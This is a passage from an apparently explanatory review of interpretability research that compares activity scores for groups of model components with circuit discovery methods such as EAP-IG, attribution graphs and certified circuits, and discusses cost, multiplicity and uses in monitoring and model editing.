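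These are AUROC figures, so a transferred probe still needs a new threshold. A group can't be transferred in the same way, because the components it lists exist only in the original model. If the localizer inputs are still available, the investigator can rebuild the group by running them through the new model.

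## How the results compare with circuit analysis

Researchers who identify a circuit claim that particular components, connected in a particular way, compute a behaviour, which is a larger claim than an activity score supports. Even so, two findings count against treating groups as just a rough approximation to circuits. Researchers who search for the circuit behind one behaviour often find many different ones, and the most detailed circuit diagrams become readable only after someone sorts their parts into functional groups.

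### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit search treats the network as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each node reads the sum of what earlier nodes have written to the residual stream, so it has a connection, or edge, from every earlier node. The experimenter looks for a small set of edges that can still do the task when the rest are disabled.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses subject–verb agreement as one of its tasks. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet". The measure $m$ is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. To test whether an edge matters, an experimenter runs the model on the clean input, replaces the value sent along that edge with the value from the corrupted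 input, and checks whether $m$ falls.

Testing every edge this way takes one run per edge, and Makou and colleagues count 80,581 edges in a model with only 410 million parameters. Hanna and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients, as other researchers do for single components. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They keep the edges with the largest estimated effects and check how much of the behaviour those edges recover:

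$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}},$$

where $m$ is the intact model's result, $m_{\varnothing}$ is the result on corrupted input, and $m_C$ is the result when only the circuit's edges carry clean signals. With invented values of 0.7, −0.6 and 0.55, $F$ is 1.15/1.3, or about 0.88. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85. Another method, ACDC, starts from the whole graph and removes each edge whose loss changes the output by less than a set threshold.

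An attribution graph explains a single prediction rather than a task. In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the graph's nodes are individual neurons at particular tokens. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the summed raw scores of the model's five most likely next tokens. *ADAG* drops neurons that contribute less than 0.5% of that sum, then calculates the strength of the edges between the rest. This calculation treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and ignores the part of attention that determines which tokens the model attends to. The graph can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first.

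### What a circuit adds

A common test question is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A group measurement might show that the groups for American geography and for capital cities are both active. A circuit also shows the order of the model's steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Texas is an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

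Given this order, disrupting the step that identifies the state should make the model name a different place, and disrupting the step from state to capital may make it answer with the state. Arora and colleagues tested both predictions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the neurons labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7% and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without the neurons that promote capital cities, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%.

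Groups can support predictions similar to those from circuits, as when Deng and colleagues exchanged the groups that represent countries and relations. But the investigator has to find out by experiment how the groups combine, whereas a circuit specifies in advance how its parts combine.

### Cost and coverage

Finding circuits takes much more computation than scoring an existing group. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, including the search for suitable thresholds, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues limited their study to models of 2 to 8 billion parameters because their circuit-finding methods could not handle larger ones. Researchers have since applied attribution graphs to larger models, and Arora and colleagues repeated their main analyses on one with 32 billion parameters.

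Interpreting an attribution graph used to cost more than computing it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully. The paper's automated method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. Each graph covers only one next-token prediction, so annotating every token of a 500-token reply would cost $25 at 5 cents per graph, plus the cost of computing the graphs.

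Circuit searches also cover fewer kinds of behaviour. They require pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, a measurable answer, and a model that can do the task. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models are generally poor at it. It would also be hard to write a corrupted input to pair with "How far does this conversation involve deception?" A group score can be computed for any text, but only for functions that already have a group.

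Within its task, however, a circuit gives a clearer measure of how much behaviour is left unexplained. A circuit with $F = 0.85$ recovers 85% of the measured behaviour. An activity score provides no comparable figure unless someone tests whether the group is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

### Is there one circuit to find?

A behaviour can have more than one circuit, so investigators may not be able to judge a group by how closely it matches one of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each behaviour has only one circuit, using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many of its sub-networks reproduced the full network's answers without error, and several interpretations of the neurons in each sub-network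 were consistent with its computation.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network worked no better. More than one algorithm computes XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To test an algorithm, Méloux and colleagues took the value of an intermediate step from another input, inserted it into both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the two still gave the same output. Two algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

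Méloux and colleagues discuss no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, only that it let people predict or change the network's behaviour. By that standard, a well-tested group can be as good an explanation as a circuit.

#### Consistent or specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

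Consistency is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is measured by comparing the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed with the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. The table gives results for two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching.

| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
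|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks hardly change between examples or between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, and 14 of those were feed-forward blocks. A whole block serves so many functions that almost any task needs it. Circuits made of neurons are far more specific to a task, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. In the one model where SAE latents were tested, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

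The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. For circuits of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared parts divided by all distinct parts). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Li and Subramani removed the selected parts without regard to the connections between them, so their specificity test applies to groups as much as to circuits. Their neuron results agree with those of Han and colleagues, who also found that removing a group of neurons did most harm within the group's own domain. Consistency was low, but each example's circuit contains a tenth of the model's neurons, or between 23,000 and 35,000, so the 3.9% that recur still number around 1,000. Removing these recurring neurons did substantial harm on most tasks. An investigator who wants a group for addition can use them without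 claiming that they are everything the model uses for a given sum.

#### Two analysts, two circuits

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 Small chooses a name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, the best-known case in circuit research. Mahale varied seven of the analyst's choices, including the attribution method, the replacement activations and the measure of success, using only options from published software. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of which part of the network contributes most and how widely the circuit is spread. The EU's AI Act might require a company to file this kind of statement.

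Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour came from early layers. The next, with 28.5%, was that it came from late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, because a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 will get different descriptions. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits under the same conditions disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry information. The experiment covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit,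 and some measures of success lost far more combinations this way than others.

#### Different circuits, same computation?

Different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in five models that had to copy a sequence. Given "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". They searched for circuits using common words in some cases and rare words in others, which leaves the task unchanged.

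In the largest model, two searches using words of the same frequency had an average edge overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for searches using words of different frequencies. Edges found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on that range, so different circuit diagrams are weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the edges common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable sub-networks. They did not test whether the differences matter at the level of individual token positions or of features inside a component.

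Mahale concludes that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The evidence for this answer is weaker than the figure makes it seem. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size. A circuit that is right about half the time barely reproduces the behaviour, so we can learn little from it about the model's mechanism. When circuits are right 95% of the time, kappa depends on a few errors, which could differ even if the circuits reach their correct answers in the same way. Makou and colleagues used better circuits. In the four larger models, nearly all of them recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

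Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Both results could therefore hold, because one method may sample equivalent sub-networks, while different methods and settings may select parts that behave differently. Either way, when a group doesn't match a published circuit, that circuit may be only one of many.

#### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep only the stable parts of a circuit. The method deletes examples at random, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this many times. A part goes into the certified circuit if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and stays out if the share that reject it exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise the method makes no decision.

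The decisions come with a guarantee. They hold, at a chosen level of confidence, for any set of examples that differs from the original by at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements, where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the chance of deleting each example. Suppose that $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, which gives $r = 5$. If someone replaces five examples, a run deletes all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and the replacement then makes no difference. It can therefore affect at most 41% of the runs. A part that more than 95% of runs selected would still have a majority. The price is that each run sees only about a tenth of the examples.

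In tests on image models and GPT-2 Small, certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate. The language circuits used up to 80% fewer edges at equal or higher accuracy. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so it would not settle a disagreement between analysts who use different methods. A circuit can also be perfectly stable without being specific, and Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and blocks came close to this.

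The procedure also works for groups. In the image experiments, Anani and colleagues certified the highest-scoring neurons in each layer without claiming anything about their connections. Someone using a localizer could certify a group's members in the same way.

### Where the two approaches meet

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B typically contains 600 to 5,000 features. That is too many to follow, so researchers merge features that seem to play the same role into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Supernodes are groups in the sense used for activity measurements, though researchers usually form each one for a single prompt or a small family of prompts. Three teams have automated the merging, each using a different kind of similarity.

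#### Clustering by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues describe each neuron with two lists. One records how much each input token contributed to its activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. For each prompt, they calculate the cosine similarity of two neurons' lists, once for inputs and once for outputs, and set negative values to zero. They then combine the two similarities $a$ and $b$ with a harmonic mean:

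$$s = \frac{2ab}{a + b}.$$

The harmonic mean, $s$, is high only when both similarities are high. In an invented example, two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their output similarity is negative, so it counts as zero, and $s$ is 0. An ordinary mean would give 0.45 and might group them together. Using the harmonic mean addresses the mismatch between upstream and downstream similarity that Lange and colleagues found.

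Averaging $s$ over prompts gives a similarity for every pair of neurons. A spectral clustering algorithm uses these similarities to divide the neurons into a number of clusters that the researchers choose. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for standard methods. But the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that members are much closer to their own cluster than to others.

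A language model then wrote a description of each group, and another model tried to predict the group's behaviour from the description. On eight supernodes that people had assembled by hand, the language model's descriptions of what drives the group scored 0.77 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of the group's effects on the output, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The language model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts according to the same kind of score.

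#### Clustering by description

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. To test the supernodes, a language model used each one's description to pick out the texts that activate it, on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The model was right about 82% of the time for both human and automatic supernodes, compared with 50% for guessing. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the method found the intermediate state or country 97 times.

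The method does not account for where features are in the network or how they connect. It also depends on descriptions of single features, which did not capture the common theme in several groups that Deng and colleagues built. On arithmetic questions, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had established. The evaluation may also favour automatic supernodes, because it uses the same kind of description that produced them.

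#### Clustering by response, tested by swapping

Birardi and Paulo write four or five related prompts for each question and group features into supernodes by how they respond across these prompts. Their test comes closest to checking a circuit's predictions. They suppress the supernodes for one item, amplify those for another, and see whether the model's answer changes to match the second. For example, suppressing the Dallas and Texas supernodes and amplifying those for another state and one of its cities should make the model name that state's capital.

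| Questions about | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages are the share of swaps in which the intended answer appeared. The researchers tried up to seven combinations of steps for each pair and searched for a strength that worked, so the supernode swaps had many chances to succeed. They also searched for the best strength in the controls, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. The method worked best for state capitals and books and poorly for painters.

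In a separate test with Austin as the target answer, automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 of 49 other states and human-made ones for 38. The human annotator used only 21 features, while the automatic method placed 458 in supernodes for the same graph. Very different sets of features can therefore support nearly the same prediction.

### Do language and reasoning use different circuits?

The localizer results for language suggest that language and reasoning are largely separate in models, as they are in the human brain. Hanna and colleagues tested this using circuits in five models. Five of their ten tasks concern the form of language, such as grammatical agreement, choosing "never" or "ever", and forming the plural of a made-up word. The other five require keeping track of objects, comparing years or recalling capitals.

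The division between language-form tasks and the other tasks barely shows in the edges their circuits share. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of language-form tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of other tasks and for mixed pairs. Circuits of different sizes can't overlap completely, which makes these values look somewhat lower than they should. For example, the agreement circuit used 0.71% of the model's edges and the circuit for identifying the colours of objects used 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24.

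Similarly, the groups that Kryvosheieva and colleagues built for agreement had little in common with those they built for other points of grammar. Both approaches therefore provide evidence against the idea that a single set of parts handles all of grammar.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, and this time the division did appear. Circuits for language form did better on other language-form tasks than on the remaining tasks, while the other circuits did worse on language-form tasks than on the rest. This second finding rules out the possibility that language-form tasks are simply easier for any circuit. Circuits within each group seem to have something in common that counting shared edges does not detect.

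Hanna and colleagues also criticise the localizer evidence. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and models break down when such neurons are even slightly disturbed. If the localizer picked these neurons because of their large activations, setting them to zero would damage the model whatever their function.

Setting activations to zero is risky, but large activations alone do not raise a component's $t$-value, because multiplying them all by 20 multiplies both the difference between the averages and the spread by 20, which leaves $t$ unchanged. Han and colleagues also found separate domains when they replaced activations with values from a matched problem instead of zero. Evidence for some division between language and reasoning now comes from both groups and circuits, though neither supports a sharp boundary.

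### Which approach suits which purpose

Only group scores and similar readings are cheap enough for screening millions of conversations. Circuit analysis becomes affordable once a monitor has reduced the number of conversations to examine. In the earlier invented example, 172 of 10 million turns remained after a language model checked the flagged ones. Annotating one dense graph for each, at the token with the highest score, would cost about $100.

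An investigator who wants to explain a single failure needs an attribution graph, because they don't know in advance which functions were involved. Arora and colleagues examined a prompt in which a user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and is in a hurry. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes told the user to take all five. They found that 28% of its replies to this prompt gave harmful advice.

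The researchers traced about 150 variations of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. Removing 13 neurons that respond to "pills" and steer the reply towards safety raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%, and removing them lowered it to 12%. A score for a "medical safety" group might have shown that something was wrong, but it would not have pointed to the word "ridiculous". The explanation is incomplete, since removing the safety neurons also made 21% of replies incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

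The same case shows that explaining a behaviour may not reveal a good way to change it. Doubling the safety neurons reduced harmful advice only from 28% to 20%. Removing a cluster of 51 other neurons eliminated it, but Arora and colleagues think this cluster handles instruction-following in general, so removing it could harm many other replies. An editor needs parts with few other uses, which favours neurons over whole heads or blocks. A circuit can help the editor choose which step to change. To correct a wrong capital for Texas, for instance, the editor would change the step from state to capital, not the step that places Dallas in Texas. The editor then has to measure the side effects, because a diagram of one task doesn't show what else its parts do.

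Safety claims need evidence that doesn't depend on who does the analysis. Mahale proposes that anyone making such a claim should list every defensible way of doing the analysis, decide in advance how to translate results into statements, and report how often the most common statement appears. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses would have to agree on that statement, but for the GPT-2 circuits 41.1% did.

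The same rule would suit groups, whose scores also depend on the choice of components, baseline and threshold. For example, if a refusal group were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones in 170 of 200 defensible analyses (invented numbers), the claim would pass at a tolerance of 20% but fail at 10%. A claim that a model *cannot* do something is much harder to support with either approach, because if several sub-networks can produce the same behaviour, finding one of them inactive doesn't rule out the others.
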